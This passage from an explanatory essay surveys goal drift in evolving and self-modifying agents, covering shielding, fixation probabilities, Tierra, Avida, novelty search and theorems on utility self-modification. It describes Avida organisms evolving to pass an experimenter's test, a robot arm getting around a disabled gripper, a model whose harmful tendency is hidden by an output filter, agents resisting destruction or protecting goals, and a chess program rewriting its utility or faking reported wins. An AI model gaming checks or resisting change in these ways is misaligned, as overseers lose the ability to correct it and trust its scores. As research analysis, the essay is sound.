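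The population's extinction involves a side effect of this success, which Ackley and Littman call shielding. Once organisms approach plants from birth, they no longer need a liking for plants to teach them to do so. A mutation that weakens the liking then does little harm, so selection rarely removes it. As Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo put it, a well-adapted, hard-wired action network insulates a badly adapted learning network from selection.

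Shielding could even protect a goal that would otherwise be fatal. Suppose organisms flee carnivores from birth, and a mutation makes one organism's evaluation network rate carnivores as good. Learning now pushes the mutant towards its predators. But if its inborn tendency to flee is too strong for a lifetime of learning to reverse, the mutant survives almost as well as its siblings and passes the mutation on to its descendants. When the tendency to flee later weakens, or a new situation requires organisms to learn again, the goals they learn from may by then be useless or harmful.

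This is a plausible account of how a population could lose its goals while its behaviour still looks healthy, but it is an interpretation of one history. To find out how often shielding leads to extinction, somebody would have to run many long-lived populations, preferably restarting some with the original evaluation genes restored.

### How chance changes a goal

Population genetics gives a more general reason to expect shielded goals to change. A carnivore may kill a well-adapted organism before it can reproduce, and a badly adapted one may survive by luck. Chance therefore affects which variants spread, and a harmful variant sometimes reaches fixation, meaning that every member of the population carries it.

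Take a population of constant size N in which each individual carries one copy of every gene, an arrangement called haploid. One member is born with a new variant that changes its expected number of offspring by a fraction s, so that s is −0.01 for a 1 per cent disadvantage. The geneticist Motoo Kimura published the standard approximation for the probability of fixation in 1962. For a haploid population it is

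P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

As s approaches zero, P approaches 1/N, which is the case of neutral drift. If no variant has an advantage, every current copy of the gene is equally likely to become the ancestor of all later copies.

| Disadvantage of the new variant | Chance of takeover, N = 100 | Chance of takeover, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.90% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.32% | about 1 in 24 billion |

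In a population of 100, a goal that reduces its owner's offspring by one in a thousand is almost as likely to take over as one that has no effect on reproduction. A goal with a 1 per cent disadvantage is still about a third as likely to take over as one with no effect, but in a population of 1,000 it almost never does. Roughly, selection can reliably remove a harmful goal only if its disadvantage is larger than 1/N, where N is the population size.

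The exact figures depend on how the population reproduces. Kimura's approximation suits a population in which each generation replaces the last. In a model that Patrick Moran proposed in 1958, individuals die and are replaced one at a time, roughly as they are in a simulated world. Under Moran's model, a variant with a 1 per cent disadvantage has a 0.58 per cent chance of taking over a population of 100 and less than a one in a million chance of taking over a population of 1,000, so the conclusion is the same.

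Selection is an anchor in the sense used earlier, but its strength depends on how much a goal affects reproduction and on how large the population is. Suppose mutation turns a better version of a goal into a worse one as often as the reverse. By Kimura's formula, a population of 100 will have the better version about 88 per cent of the time if the two versions differ in reproductive success by 1 per cent, but only about 55 per cent of the time if they differ by 0.1 per cent. Real mutation probably makes goals worse more often than better, since there are usually more ways to spoil a useful goal than to restore it.

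Natural selection therefore keeps a goal stable only while the goal affects reproduction. After that, the goal may persist by chance for a long time, but nothing corrects it when it changes.

### What rates of change reveal

The same arithmetic helps to identify the genes that matter. Suppose a gene mutates in one birth in 1,000. A population of 100 then produces a new variant about once every ten generations. If the variants are neutral, one in 100 of them takes over, which makes one takeover per 1,000 generations on average. A population of 1,000 produces ten times as many variants, but each has a tenth of the chance of taking over, so the rate is the same. A neutral gene therefore changes at its mutation rate, whatever the population size.

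A gene that organisms depend on changes more slowly, because most mutations to it are harmful and selection removes them. If each new variant carried a 1 per cent disadvantage, one would take over the population of 100 only about once in 3,200 generations. Ackley and Littman compared rates of change in this way to infer which genes their organisms depended on. If a population first depends on learning and later on instinct, its evaluation genes should change slowly at first and then faster, while change in the genes for the corresponding actions should slow down.

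The method has limits. A gene may change quickly because it does nothing or because selection favours new versions of it, and the two cases can look alike without a known neutral gene for comparison. A slow rate is also only an average over the past. Most importantly for shielding, a gene that has no effect on reproduction now may become vital after the next change in the environment, and its present rate of change can't be used to predict this.

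### How much difference shielding makes

The formula also shows how strongly shielding can weaken selection. If losing a liking for plants reduces reproduction by 5 per cent in organisms that have to learn to eat, the loss has about one chance in 209,000 of taking over a population of 100. If innate behaviour makes up for nine-tenths of the harm, the disadvantage falls to 0.5 per cent and the chance rises to about one in 171. At the mutation rate used above, the expected wait for the loss falls from about 2 million generations to about 1,700.

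If the innate behaviour later breaks down, selection can act on the liking again, but recovery takes time. A mutation that restores the liking would now have a 5 per cent advantage but would still die out by chance about nine times in ten. If the right mutation occurs in one birth in 1,000, it takes about 105 generations for a version to appear that will take over, and longer if restoring the liking requires a rare combination of mutations. A population in serious trouble may die out before then.

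Learned behaviour can also shield a goal gene from selection. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that Ackley and Littman fed health and energy directly into the evaluation network. An organism that values energy can learn to eat plants even if it is indifferent to the sight of them, because eating raises its energy. Valuing energy makes other goals redundant, such as a liking for plants, so selection has little effect on them.

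Learning weakens selection on a gene when it narrows the differences in reproduction between carriers of the gene's different versions. It can also widen those differences and strengthen selection, if organisms with slightly better genes learn much more than the rest.

### Evolving the motivation itself

Batali and Grundy studied how goals could first evolve in organisms that aren't told which of their sensations matter. They use the term "motivation system" for whatever an animal uses to judge how its actions affect its reproduction. They argue that because pleasure and benefit are different things, an animal has to evolve a tendency to feel pleasure in what benefits it. It also can't learn all its motives. Learning requires a way to judge the results, and if that were learned too, it would require another, so at least one motive has to be innate.

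Their simulated worlds are much more abstract than a grid of plants and carnivores. Each has 16 states and four actions. In the simplest one, a state is a row of four binary digits, and each action flips one of them. A state with exactly two 1s adds a point to the agent's fitness, a state with three or four 1s subtracts a point, and any other state leaves fitness unchanged. Every action changes the state, so an agent cannot stay in a state that scores. The best it can do is alternate between two 1s and one 1, for an average of half a point per step. The agent's inputs include neither the scoring rule nor the score.

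In some of these worlds, agents evolved motivation systems accurate enough to guide learning towards better behaviour. Learning populations sometimes outperformed populations with only innate behaviour, and their innate behaviour improved over the generations, consistent with the Baldwin effect. In other worlds this did not happen, and the result depended strongly on the details of the world and of the agents' networks. Combining learning with evolution therefore does not reliably produce the Baldwin effect.

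The motivation systems that evolved systematically misrepresented the world, often in ways that made the agents behave better, for instance by making important features easier to learn. Similarly, an animal that mistakenly fears every snake-shaped stick may live longer than one that stops to check. These distortions complicate any attempt to detect drift by comparing an agent's goals with its true interests, because a growing mismatch might be a useful distortion favoured by selection or an accumulation of harmless mutations.

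Batali and Grundy expect strong selection for accurate motivation in animals whose motivation system guides their actions. Selection keeps that system accurate while behaviour depends on it, but the pressure weakens as more of the behaviour becomes innate. Their view is therefore closer to Ackley and Littman's account of shielding than the two papers' emphasis suggests.

An incomplete set of goals can also work against the selection pressure that produced it. Agents that learn only from gains in energy may stop trying to mate. One remedy is to also reward mating itself, as sexual pleasure does.

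### Rewards that keep changing

Later researchers have taken up the division of labour in Ackley and Littman's world, in which evolution supplies the reward and learning finds out how to get it. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tries to close the gap between evolution and learning with a reward function that leads a learning agent to maximise its evolutionary fitness. The function is intended for worlds where agents compete for a limited resource and nobody has defined fitness in advance. If this works, the agent incentive matches the explicit incentive by design, so the agent does not have to rely on evolved proxies such as hunger. Neither incentive is any closer to the ideal objective, however, because an agent that faithfully pursues its own reproduction may be far from what a designer wants.

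Ackley and Littman's organisms could acquire new habits but kept the same goals until they died, so goals could change only between generations. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2024) argues that a fixed reward function limits how well an agent can adapt. He tests RULE, an algorithm that updates the rewards themselves, in a simplified ecosystem. An agent that revises its rewards as it learns can change its goals within its lifetime, for better or worse, so its early rewards would be a poor basis for predicting what it will pursue later.

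When several kinds of agent evolve together, their goals may never settle, because how well a reward function helps an agent reproduce depends on what the others are doing. Suppose some organisms enjoy searching for food and others enjoy following the searchers. Followers do well while they are rare, but if everyone follows, nobody finds anything. The population may reach a stable mixture in which neither taste is best. In other cases it keeps cycling, like the poison-making bacteria described earlier. There is then no clear fixed point, meaning no reward function that selection would not change once the population had it. This change has a direction at each moment, so it is not neutral drift, and a larger population would not prevent it.

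### From 84 weights to a language model

The organisms in the rebuild have 28 inputs, one evaluation output and two action outputs, which comes to 84 weights. A large language model has billions of weights, and gradient descent rather than selection sets most of them. Batali and Grundy warn that their agents are so simple that words like "goal" apply to them only as metaphors. No measurement from these worlds, such as a rate of drift or a time to extinction, applies to a language model.

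The formula for fixation does not depend on what the genes encode, so it could apply more widely. If a developer kept a population of about 100 agents, varied them at random and bred from the successful ones, a change in values that reduced an agent's success by much less than 1 per cent would spread almost as easily as a neutral one. But developers rarely change language-model agents at random, and selection usually favours the highest scorers more strongly than the model assumes. The estimate is therefore a starting point for such populations, and it does not apply to a single model trained by gradient descent.

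Shielding is the more useful idea, though it applies to language models only by analogy, because they have no separate evaluation network for an engineer to compare with the rest. Still, a language model's training corrects a disposition only if the disposition affects what the training measures. If an external filter blocks every harmful answer before the score is computed, a model that tends to produce such answers may score as well as one that does not. Further training could then let the tendency grow unnoticed until somebody removed the filter or the model found a way around it. Testing the model with the filter off would expose the tendency sooner.

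## Searches that reward survival or novelty: Tierra, Avida and novelty search

Ackley and Littman's organisms carried their goals in a separate network that an experimenter could read. Other researchers have built populations of programs that have no such network and only need to copy themselves. Others have replaced survival with a rule that rewards anything new. Some of these researchers have also run the same system many times, changing only the random numbers, which helps to separate the effects of chance from those of selection.

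### Programs that copy themselves

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds short programs that copy themselves. The programs have no score to maximise. Ray considers simulations with a predefined fitness function (a formula that scores candidates) to be dead ends, because their organisms are not free to invent their own fitness functions.

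In most of his work the memory, which he calls the soup, holds 60,000 instructions. A run starts with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, called the ancestor. The ancestor finds the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts their addresses to get its length, reserves a block of memory that size and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then gets its own processor, and every program receives small slices of processing time in turn. Once the soup is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs. Older programs are generally more likely to be deleted, and programs that make errors move up the queue for deletion.

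Ray built in faults to create variation. Tierra flips a random bit about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. It also flips random bits throughout the soup at a lower rate and sometimes executes an instruction slightly incorrectly. A program cannot write to another's memory, but it can read and run another's code.

That last rule made parasites possible. The ancestor marks its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. A mutation to the third digit of the first pattern turns it into the second, so the program treats the start of its copying routine as its own end. It measures itself as 45 instructions long instead of 80, and its offspring lacks the copying routine. This offspring cannot reproduce alone, but in a soup with ancestors it finds the pattern 1100 in a neighbour and runs the neighbour's routine to copy itself. Because it has only 45 instructions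 to copy, it outcompetes its host.

Programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the parasites, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control of the parasite's processor and gives it the hyper-parasite's location and size, so the processor copies the hyper-parasite from then on. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. The hyper-parasites' descendants included programs that could reproduce only in groups, and cheats that exploited the groups. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes, reports that Ray had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

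The explicit incentive, to survive and copy, stayed the same throughout, but the best way to satisfy it kept changing because each program's surroundings consisted largely of other programs. The change was directional, since selection favoured the parasites for their short code. Calling it goal drift would stretch the term, because a program of 80 instructions has no goal separate from what it does. But Tierra does show that the size of a change in code is a poor predictor of the size of the change in behaviour. At five bits per instruction, the ancestor has 400 bits, and flipping a single bit was enough to start a line of parasites.

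### A test that became part of the environment

Avida is a later platform of the same kind. Its organisms can gain processing speed by performing computations, such as checking whether two numbers are equal, and the extra speed lets them reproduce sooner. Lehman and colleagues report an experiment by Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, on how organisms cope with high mutation rates. To isolate the effect he was studying, he had to keep the organisms from reproducing faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent.

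Reproduction rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them. Ofria changed the test to supply random inputs like those in the main environment. This helped, but organisms then evolved to perform the profitable computations only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck and reproduced faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent during the run and removing any organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

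Mutation produced organisms that responded to the test inputs in many different ways. The test deleted those whose responses revealed their speed, and the others multiplied. "Deception" is the wrong word for this because nothing in the organisms represented an experimenter.

A test is also weaker than it looks when a population meets it repeatedly. Suppose a fast mutant has a 90 per cent chance of performing the computation, and so of failing the test. If 20 such mutants arise independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Since Ofria's system tested an organism only when a mutation occurred, exact copies of a mutant that passed would not be tested.

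An experimenter who looked only at the test results would have seen a population that was not speeding up. Tests of an evolving population's goals could fail in the same way if the experimenter also used them to decide which agents to keep. No one knows how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate the frequency.

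### A costly trait that persisted

In a contrasting anecdote from the collection, organisms in Aevol, another platform for digital evolution, can secrete a substance that helps all their neighbours but reduces their own fitness. The experimenters kept this penalty low until secretion had evolved and then raised it. Most populations quickly lost all their secretion genes. A few kept them, and did so consistently when the experimenters repeated the high-penalty stage many times from the same starting populations.

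In the populations that kept secreting, the secretion genes often overlapped with genes for vital metabolism in the digital genome. A mutation that stopped secretion was therefore likely to damage metabolism too, and selection removed it. Nobody had designed this overlap, but it helped preserve secretion. A disposition, whether harmful or not, may last longer if a system cannot lose it without losing something it needs to succeed.

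Selection can even suppress variation. When researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, expecting better results, the populations turned mutation off. Because most mutations are harmful, this helped in the short run, but it also stopped further adaptation. An evolving system that controls its own rate of change may therefore stagnate rather than drift. Lehman and colleagues add that this does not happen when selection is less focused on short-term gains.

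### Rewarding whatever is new

In Tierra, new forms are a by-product of the struggle to survive. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) proposes rewarding novelty itself. Kenneth Stanley had the idea while breeding pictures on a website called Picbreeder, when a picture of an alien face began to look like a car. He had not been trying to make a car, and he doubted that anyone trying to make one would have started from a face.

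Their algorithm, novelty search, repeats four steps:

1. Run each candidate and describe what it did by a few numbers. For a robot in a maze, these are the coordinates of the point where it stopped.
2. Compare the description with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates, and find the k most similar ones.
3. Score the candidate by its average distance from those k neighbours.
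4. Breed from the highest scorers, and add a candidate to the archive if its score exceeds a threshold.

If x is the candidate's behaviour and μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours, the score is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)].

In the maze experiments, the distance between two robots means the squared distance between their stopping points. If k is 3, for example, a robot whose nearest neighbours stopped 1, 2 and 3 units away scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. If they stopped 10, 11 and 12 units away, it scores about 122.

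Lehman and Stanley compared this rule with an ordinary fitness function that rewarded robots for stopping close to the exit. Both searches used NEAT, which starts with small neural networks and gradually adds to them. A third search chose parents at random, as a control. In the harder of two mazes, a robot had to move away from the exit for some time before it could get there. Lehman and Stanley also tried this maze with two walls removed, so that robots could leave the maze.

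| Search | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved | Hard maze without two walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Fitness | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Random selection | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tried |

Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while fitness-based search needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, the fitness function led robots into dead ends near the exit, where any small change of route lowered their score. Lehman and Stanley call such a function deceptive. Novelty search left the dead ends because, after a few robots had stopped there, another robot stopping there received almost no novelty score.

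Once the maze was no longer enclosed, a robot could score as novel by stopping somewhere different in the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then did not perform significantly better than fitness-based search. The method depends on an environment that limits the number of trivial ways to be different.

A related paper, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, concludes more generally that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful it is to measure progress towards it. The maze results fit this claim, but they come from one deliberately deceptive task, and the designers' aim still influenced the search. They described each robot by its stopping point because they wanted robots to reach a place. When they described each robot by its fitness score instead, so that robots on opposite sides of the exit could count as identical, novelty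 search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

### What the description leaves out

If the maze contained a vase, one robot might go around it and another might knock it over before both stopped at the same point. The two robots would have identical descriptions and novelty scores. Selection would therefore not favor the careful robot, and carefulness could change by neutral drift, like the shielded goals of Ackley and Littman's organisms.

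Carelessness may not stay neutral. If the shortest way to an unexplored corner goes through the vase, careless robots will reach the corner first and leave more offspring. Carelessness then spreads because it helps robots reach new places, even though the scoring rule does not include it.

Adding the vase to the description would not protect it. If a third number recorded how many vases a robot broke, the first robot to break one would differ from every robot in the archive, and the search would reward it for that. With ten vases in the maze, the search would go on to look for robots that break two, five or all ten. The description determines which differences novelty search explores, but it can't mark any of them as bad. The designer has to do that with a separate rule, such as a minimal criterion that excludes any robot that breaks a vase.

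Lehman and Stanley suggest that the description of behaviour should probably leave out dimensions unrelated to the objective. This makes sense for efficiency, but a designer who follows this advice will omit the side effects that a safety test ought to record. Recording more may not harm the search much. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its route, or 400 numbers, the search solved the hard maze without a significant loss of performance.

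Searches for variety can also get around restrictions. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that looks for the best candidate of each behavioural type. The task was to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The researchers then disabled the gripper's ability to open and close, and expected the arm to do little more than push the box about. The search found movements that hit the box in a way that forced the gripper open, so that it closed on the box. A designer who relies on a physical limit to keep behaviour acceptable should expect a search for variety to try behaviours that could get around it.

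### Courses that evolve with their walkers

In 2019, Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced POET, the system of evolving obstacle courses mentioned earlier. It keeps a set of courses, each paired with a simulated two-legged walker that is learning to cross it. From time to time it creates new courses by altering existing ones, for instance by widening the gaps or roughening the ground. It rejects new courses that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and favours those least like earlier courses. It also tries walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's walker if another does better on it.

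POET's preference for novelty applies to its courses. Each walker learns from a reward for moving forward without falling, and the formula for that reward is fixed. The walkers therefore have less room to drift in what they pursue than Tierran programs do.

POET's walkers can still drift in behavior that the reward does not measure, such as care with fragile objects. They can also lose habits when the courses change. POET limits the number of active courses and retires the oldest, so the walkers may stop meeting the obstacles that made a habit useful. Further training could then erase it, even though the reward formula was the same on every course.

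### Running evolution again

If an undirected search ended in the same place every time, a designer could learn about its dangers from a few trial runs. Taylor and Hallam's *Replaying the Tape* (1998) reported 19 runs of Cosmos, a platform similar to Tierra. The runs had the same ancestors and settings and differed only in their random number seed.

Some measures, such as population size and age at death, were very similar across the runs. Others, such as program length and replication time, changed during the runs and reached noticeably different values. But when Taylor and Hallam compared the changes between successive sample points, no run differed significantly from any other. They infer that the runs behaved in the same general way and that small differences accumulated, as in the random-walk model described earlier. The comparison used only ten sample points per run, so it could have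 missed modest differences.

One inherited setting in Cosmos provides a fairly clear case of neutral drift. Each program carries a flaw rate, which determines how often its instructions misfire and can itself mutate. In 16 runs the flaw rate stayed close to the ancestral value. In the other three, the whole population moved to a higher rate, with no corresponding change in how many accurate or faulty copies the programs made. Taylor and Hallam attribute these shifts to random drift. All three were upward, but three shifts would agree in direction a quarter of the time if upward and downward shifts were equally likely. An inherited goal with as little effect on reproduction could presumably spread through a population in the same way.

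Taylor and Hallam recommend at least nine runs with different seeds to be confident of seeing a variety of results. That is too few to rule out a rare bad outcome, because if one run in ten ends badly, all nine will end well about 39 per cent of the time. Complex abilities also vary between runs. In an Avida experiment by Richard Lenski and colleagues, the most complex function rewarded evolved in only about half of the populations, and the number of instructions used to perform it ranged from 17 to 43.

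Later experiments examined how a population's past affects its later evolution. Bundy (2021), in *Replaying Life's Virtual Tape*, attributes evolutionary change to adaptation through selection, chance through random variation, and history through inheritance. To tell these apart, an experimenter can evolve several populations separately, copy each one many times, and move all the copies to a new environment. Differences among copies of the same population are due to chance. Differences between the averages for each population's copies also reflect the populations' histories, and a shift common to all the populations points to adaptation.

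Daniel Wagenaar and Christoph Adami used this approach with digital organisms in 2004. They found that history mattered less, and adaptation more, when the new environment was very different from the old one. In both similar and dissimilar environments, populations quickly lost the ability to perform computations that no longer earned a reward. This suggests that good behaviour instilled early may not last after the incentives change, at least where keeping the behaviour reduces fitness or mutation can easily destroy it.

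Ecoffet and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that such studies had not examined chance and history from the standpoint of safety, or in recent open-ended search algorithms. The studies also measured abilities and rates of copying, which are at best loosely related to goals.

### Wandering searches and steady agents

A search can keep changing direction while each agent it produces stays the same. In the maze experiments, evolution altered the robots' networks between generations, but each finished robot had a fixed network. Robots that solved the maze typically went straight through it, whether their ancestors had been selected for novelty or for fitness, so selection for novelty did not make the robots seek novelty themselves. In the medium maze, the networks from novelty search also had about a third as many connections on average as those from fitness-based search (25 against 67), which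 might make them easier to inspect.

Someone who takes one robot from the archive and uses it without further training therefore has little reason to fear that its goals will drift, but the search may have given it bad habits that the description did not record. Drift becomes a continuing problem when the search stays in use and each new generation replaces the last.

The instruction to seek novelty never changes, but it doesn't act as a fixed objective, because the archive grows and the same behaviour earns less each time it recurs. A robot that scored 122 early in the run might score 2 later, so the scores can't be used to judge which of two robots is better. Unlike an anchor, the archive pushes the search away from past behaviour. It doesn't push traits outside the behaviour description either towards or away from their past values.

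### Whether seeking novelty conflicts with having coherent goals

The success of novelty search has prompted a more ambitious argument that if searches for novelty do better than searches for a goal, agents that guard their goals will lose out to less coherent competitors. An agent is coherent, in the sense defined by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, if its choices obey certain axioms of consistency. It then acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a single utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Theorists often expect such an agent to protect its goals from change, because it would achieve less of what it now wants if it later wanted something else.

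One objection is that seeking novelty can be coherent. A utility function can assign value to novelty, and an agent with other goals has reason to explore because what it learns may be useful later. If incoherent search worked better, a coherent agent could use it as a tool.

The argument's defenders doubt that an agent could keep control of such a tool. They say that if the search is superior, an agent that relies on it may gradually stop being separate from it. They add that organisms from bacteria to people have done well despite violating the axioms, presumably because perfect consistency isn't worth the computation it would take.

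The maze experiments cannot settle this, because neither search could plan. The fitness-based search bred from the robots that stopped nearest the exit, and could not work out that a detour would help. An agent that could recognise a dead end might pursue its goal by exploring elsewhere. A better test would compare two systems that both design search strategies, one rewarded for reaching a goal and the other for finding new strategies.

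Many capable agents could resist being destroyed or try to gain resources even if their preferences never cohere into a single utility function. Such an agent could consistently protect its own survival while its other aims kept changing.

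## Agents that can rewrite their own utility function

In the populations described so far, mutation altered the goals, and selection or chance determined which alterations lasted. An agent that can read and edit its own code can instead consider a new goal before adopting it. Several researchers have proved theorems about what such an agent will choose. These theorems give the clearest reason to think that some goals can persist without outside help, and also show how much an agent needs for that to happen.

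### The argument for goal preservation

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will, among other tendencies, tend to protect their goals unless something counteracts this. An agent considering a new goal can judge it only by the goal it already has. Changing goals would usually make the agent do less to achieve its current one, so it declines to change.

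*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a mutation or a malicious suggestion gave it the goal of burning books, it would spend the rest of its existence destroying what it now values. A change of goal affects every later action, so such an agent should be more careful about editing its goals than about almost anything else. Omohundro also expects it to write out its goals explicitly, because later versions will edit the code too, and their edits can serve the present goals only if those goals are clear.

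Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which arise because an agent has to physically store its utility function. The function might reward the agent for setting the stored copy to zero. Storage might take up so many resources that the agent deletes parts of the function it never expects to use. The third exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is that an agent that visibly acquires a taste for revenge may deter attackers, even if taking revenge would leave it worse off. Omohundro considers the first two unlikely, but the third has turned out to matter more.

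### Rewriting only after a proof

Five years earlier, Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had made judgement by the present goal part of a design. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program with two components. One deals with the outside world, and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. It looks for a rewrite of the program together with a proof that

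utility of rewriting now > utility of continuing to search.

When the machine finds such a pair, it makes the rewrite. The value of continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine does not make the first small improvement it finds if waiting is worth more. Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine makes is optimal in this sense if its axioms are consistent.

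The machine may rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher and the utility function, but it can adopt a new utility function only after proving that the change is better according to the old one. It might be able to prove this for a function that ranks every achievable outcome in the same order but takes less time to compute, though normally not for one that favours different outcomes.

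The requirement that a Gödel machine prove a rewrite useful before making it protects only what the machine's utility function values. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one action as fast as possible. In such an environment, the machine may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher. This rewrite would meet the requirement even if the designer had wanted the machine to keep getting smarter.

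A Gödel machine must also ignore any improvement that it cannot prove, and any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. This limits the machine's improvement more than it threatens its goals, because the machine doesn't change its code without a proof. But proofs about realistic programs are so hard to find that practical systems do without them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits itself, relies on benchmark tests instead, so Schmidhuber's theorem does not cover it.

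### Hibbard's proposition

Hibbard proved a version of Omohundro's claim for agents that plan ahead in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). A policy is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action. Hibbard's policies also return the policy to use at the following step, which may be different. The agent chooses the action and next policy that together have the highest expected utility, with utility multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each step of delay.

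The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some point the agent switches to a new policy because this is strictly better. Then the new policy must be worth more than the old one after at least one possible observation, so it must pick a combination of action and successor that is worth more than the old policy's pick. But the old policy, by definition, always picks the combination that is worth the most, so no such new policy exists.

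The result assumes that the discount factor stays constant, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes policy only for a strict improvement. Hibbard finds the last assumption reasonable because an agent has no reason to modify itself without a gain. Still, many policies may tie for best, and an agent that broke ties at random could drift among them. Hibbard's proposition does not establish whether this would do any harm.

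### Three agents, three theorems

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, dropped the assumption about ties and found that the outcome depends on how an agent calculates the value of its future. In their model, every action combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function for the next step. The agent can choose any modification at any time. Real agents are more limited, but an agent that refuses every harmful modification when all are available will also refuse when fewer are.

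They compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its current utility function, but predicts that its current policy will go on choosing its actions whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent also scores the future by its current utility function, and predicts that the modified policy will choose its actions.

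In each case the value of an action is the expected utility of the next step plus the discounted value of what follows. If γ is the discount factor, E an expectation and V the value of the later steps, the three calculations are

hedonistic: E[new utility + γ × V(current policy)]

ignorant: E[current utility + γ × V(current policy)]

realistic: E[current utility + γ × V(new policy)].

The hedonistic agent does best by switching at once to a utility function that gives every situation the maximum score of 1 (Theorem 14). Since utility per step cannot exceed 1, no future can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and the switch guarantees exactly that amount whatever happens in the world.

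According to Theorem 15, an ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting itself. If two plans are identical except that one includes a rewrite, the agent assumes that its current policy will choose every later action in both. Neither its beliefs nor its utility function refers to the rewrite, so it calculates the same value for both plans. Such an agent could damage itself by accident. For example, a Mars rover whose planning software treats its own computer as indestructible might drive into a rock and wreck the computer, because its calculations don't count that damage as a loss.

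Theorem 16 states that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. For the proof, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and now picks a successor policy that would act suboptimally after some observation. The agent assigns every observation a probability above zero, so the possible mistake lowers the expected value of picking that successor. Keeping the original policy would have avoided this loss, so the pick was not optimal, which contradicts the assumption. The successor must therefore be optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to each policy picked after it.

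This settles the question about ties, because however often a realistic agent rewrites itself, its actions remain as good as before by its original utility function. Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, and Everitt and colleagues point out that this is true even of ignorant agents.

The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to. A successor may have terrible plans for situations that arise only from moves the agent would never make. In theory these plans are harmless. In a physical machine, a hardware fault or an intruder could trigger one of those moves, and the machine would then follow plans that the guarantee doesn't cover. Ackley and Littman's shielded goals had the same weakness.

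### A chess program with a bug

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theorems with a program that plays chess by typing its moves. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with "everything is worth 1" by typing a command. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so a constant utility per step adds up to ten times that amount. Playing chess normally earns 0.6 per step, for a total of 6. After the rewrite, the program has no reason to play well. It then earns 0.1 per step by the original utility function, for a total of 1, but 1 per step by the new one, for a total of 10.

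| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of rewriting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Declines |

The totals exclude the move during which the program decides, because the old policy makes that move whichever option the program chooses. Changing the discount factor would rescale all the totals by the same proportion, so a program that discounted the future less would make the same choice.

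The realistic program would still use another trick. Its utility is the reward that the chess interface reports, so if it could make the interface report a win at every step, it would score 1 per step by its original measure, for a total of 10, without changing its utility function. Everitt and colleagues say their result does not rule this out. This isn't goal drift, because the program has pursued reported reward from the start, but its owner ends up with a program that doesn't play chess.

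Hibbard's remedy is to define utility by the state of the world as the agent's learned model represents it. In one of his examples, the agent has to match a variable that it can predict fully on three steps out of four and must guess on the fourth. It earns an average of 0.875 per step. If it overwrote its own observations, it would lose track of the variable and its average would fall to 0.5, so it does not overwrite them. Hibbard demonstrates this in two small examples and does not claim a general proof.

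### Agents that are not yet optimal

Theorem 16 assumes that the first policy is already optimal, but no real program's is. A program with room for improvement can gain from a successor with slightly different goals. Suppose the chess program could hand over to a much stronger player whose utility function also gives a little weight to something else. If the stronger player would score 0.8 per step by the program's current utility function, switching is worth 8, compared with 6 for not switching, so a realistic program should accept.

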